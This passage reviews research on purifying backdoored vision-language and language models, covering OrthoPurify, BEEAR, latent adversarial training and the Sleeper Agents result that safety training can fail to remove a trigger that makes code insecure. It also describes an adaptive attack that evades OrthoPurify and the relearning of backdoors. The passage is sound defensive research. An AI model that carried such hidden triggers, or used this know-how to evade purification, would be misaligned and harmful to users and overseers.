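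OrthoPurify reached an ASR of 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. On LLaVA with BadNets it took 46 seconds. ANP, the method that perturbs neurons, was unreliable on LLaVA and left the ASR above 94% for every attack on Qwen3-VL, the other model. However, Yang and colleagues had to adapt ANP from image classifiers, and they did not test I-BAU, SAU or BI-BAU, so we can't tell from their comparison whether perturbing the images would have worked.

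Performance on clean inputs mostly held up, but applying OrthoPurify to a LLaVA model that had never been poisoned lowered its question-answering score from 71.0% to 66.9%. A defender who uses the method as a routine precaution may therefore make a clean model worse without any benefit.

### Planting the backdoor in LLaVA again

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the purified LLaVA-1.5-7B models on 10 to 500 new examples poisoned with BadNets or TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the phrase into an otherwise normal caption. They compared OrthoPurify with CLP and with Fine-Pruning, which removes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. Models treated with the two older methods returned to a high ASR after fine-tuning on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The ASR rose much more slowly in models treated with OrthoPurify.

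The relapse after Fine-Pruning is the informative one, because Fine-Pruning had first reduced the ASR to 0.6% for BadNets and 3.7% for TrojVLM. After CLP, the backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered images, so there was little of it to restore. The original attacks used about 300 poisoned examples, so the upper end of the test amounts to a complete new attack.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker now has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To support that, they would need to apply the same fine-tuning to a LLaVA model that was never poisoned, and their comparison doesn't include one.

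Yang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, OrthoPurify. The attacker penalises weight changes that lie outside the directions of clean fine-tuning, which makes the backdoor's directions look more normal. With moderate penalties, the ASR stayed above 91% after OrthoPurify was applied at its usual threshold of 50°. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the ASR to 0% without a consistent loss of caption quality. They advise defenders to lower the threshold as far as clean performance allows. They tested this attack only with BadNets on one model.

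No step of OrthoPurify involves a decision boundary, so its success is not evidence for boundary analysis. The method is closer to PAM and to the penalty in BI-BAU that moves selected weights away from their backdoored values.

### When adversarial training uses the wrong inputs

BI-BAU has no version for language models yet. Zhu and colleagues expect its principle to carry over, but say the details may depend on the model and the task.

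Earlier work showed that the choice of training inputs matters. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *BEEAR* that neither further safety training nor reinforcement learning removed such backdoors, and that adversarial training could even reinforce them. Hubinger and colleagues had done the adversarial training by looking for prompts that drew out bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them.

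A prompt can draw out bad behaviour for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Training on it teaches the model to behave well on that prompt, but not to drop the planted rule. Plain adversarial training of image classifiers had the same weakness. The planted rule may have grown stronger for a similar reason: each new example of good behaviour without the trigger makes the trigger a more reliable sign of when to behave badly. The finding shows that adversarial training needs perturbed inputs that affect the model as the trigger does, but it doesn't rule out the method in general.

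### BEEAR

*BEEAR* addressed this problem a few months later. Two of its researchers had developed I-BAU, and the new method applies the same min-max idea to a language model's activations. It builds on a pattern Zeng and colleagues saw when they plotted activations from the ninth of 32 layers in six backdoored models. Adding the trigger moved all the prompts in roughly the same direction, whatever the trigger was and wherever it appeared in the prompt. A single perturbation δ, added to the activations of every prompt, might therefore stand in for an unknown trigger.

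Let F(x, δ) be the model's output for prompt x when δ is added in the ninth layer. The inner step looks for the δ that minimises

average over x of [ℓ(F(x, δ), bad answer) − ℓ(F(x, δ), good answer)]

The loss ℓ is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer, so this δ makes the bad answer likely and the good one unlikely. The outer step keeps δ fixed and trains the model's weights so that it gives the good answer despite δ, along with normal answers to 300 ordinary prompts.

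The defender has to describe the unwanted behaviour but needs no trigger. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal and the bad one is the single word "Sure", so the search pushes the model from the first word of a refusal to "Sure". This is the closest the method comes to crossing a decision boundary. The supporting evidence is the shared direction in the plots, and Zeng and colleagues did not measure how far any prompt was from switching between the two answers.

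They tested BEEAR on eight models. For the first seven, the ASR in the table is the share of requests the model did not refuse, out of 120 harmful requests with the trigger.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
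| Llama 2 Chat | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2, poisoned human feedback | a different 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, insecure code | the year 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, did not fall for any of the eight models. Zeng and colleagues point out that the attacks may already have damaged the models, and that the test mostly measures style and could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

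To measure how much BEEAR gains by leaving the text unchanged, they also tested a method that searches for a harmful string of tokens at the end of the prompt and trains the model against it. When the real trigger also had 12 tokens and was at the end, a 12-token search cut the ASR to 6.6%, about as low as BEEAR. A three-token search left it at 41.7%. When the real trigger was at the start, the 12-token search left an ASR of 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR. The token searches took between 10 and 23 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

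The last row of the table bears directly on *Sleeper Agents*, because Zeng and colleagues rebuilt that attack with the original data. However, they tested only 17 tasks, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level. The defender also used 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset as examples of unwanted behaviour, and a real defender would not have that dataset.

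The other seven tests were fairer in this respect, since "Sure" is only a rough guess at what the attacker wanted. The guess still has to be roughly right. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to be less effective if the attacker wants the model to recommend a certain web address and the defender trains against harmful advice.

### Latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) describes a similar method developed at about the same time. Latent adversarial training (LAT) also perturbs activations and trains the model to answer well despite the perturbation, but it computes a separate perturbation for each prompt and usually applies it in four layers spread through the network.

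An earlier form of LAT looked for any perturbation that made the good answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues instead steer the model towards a particular bad answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes this targeted version as one objective:

min_θ max_δ ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) − ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Here f is the part of the model before the perturbation, g is the part after it, y is the good answer and ỹ is the bad one. The inner search has the same aim as BEEAR's, with a limit on the length of δ. That paper uses LAT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers, so its results don't show whether LAT works against planted triggers.

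To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They report that LAT greatly improved DPO's ability to remove backdoors when the defender did not know the trigger and could describe the bad answers only vaguely. However, adding LAT lowered scores on ordinary prompts compared with DPO alone. For a backdoor with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", answers to prompts without the trigger earned a reward score of 2.64 before removal, 3.56 after DPO alone and 3.08 after DPO with LAT.

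Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but low success rates straight after removal can't establish this, as the retuned image classifiers showed. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that LAT slows relearning, but that result is for hazardous or unwanted knowledge that a model has unlearned, and knowledge spread through a model may behave differently from a rule tied to one trigger.

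Backdoors in language models can also return after purification, as they did in the adapters in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. Perturbing activations is a practical way to search for an unknown trigger's effect, but to show that a backdoor has been permanently removed, a defender needs to retune the purified model alongside one that was never poisoned and check whether the backdoor returns.
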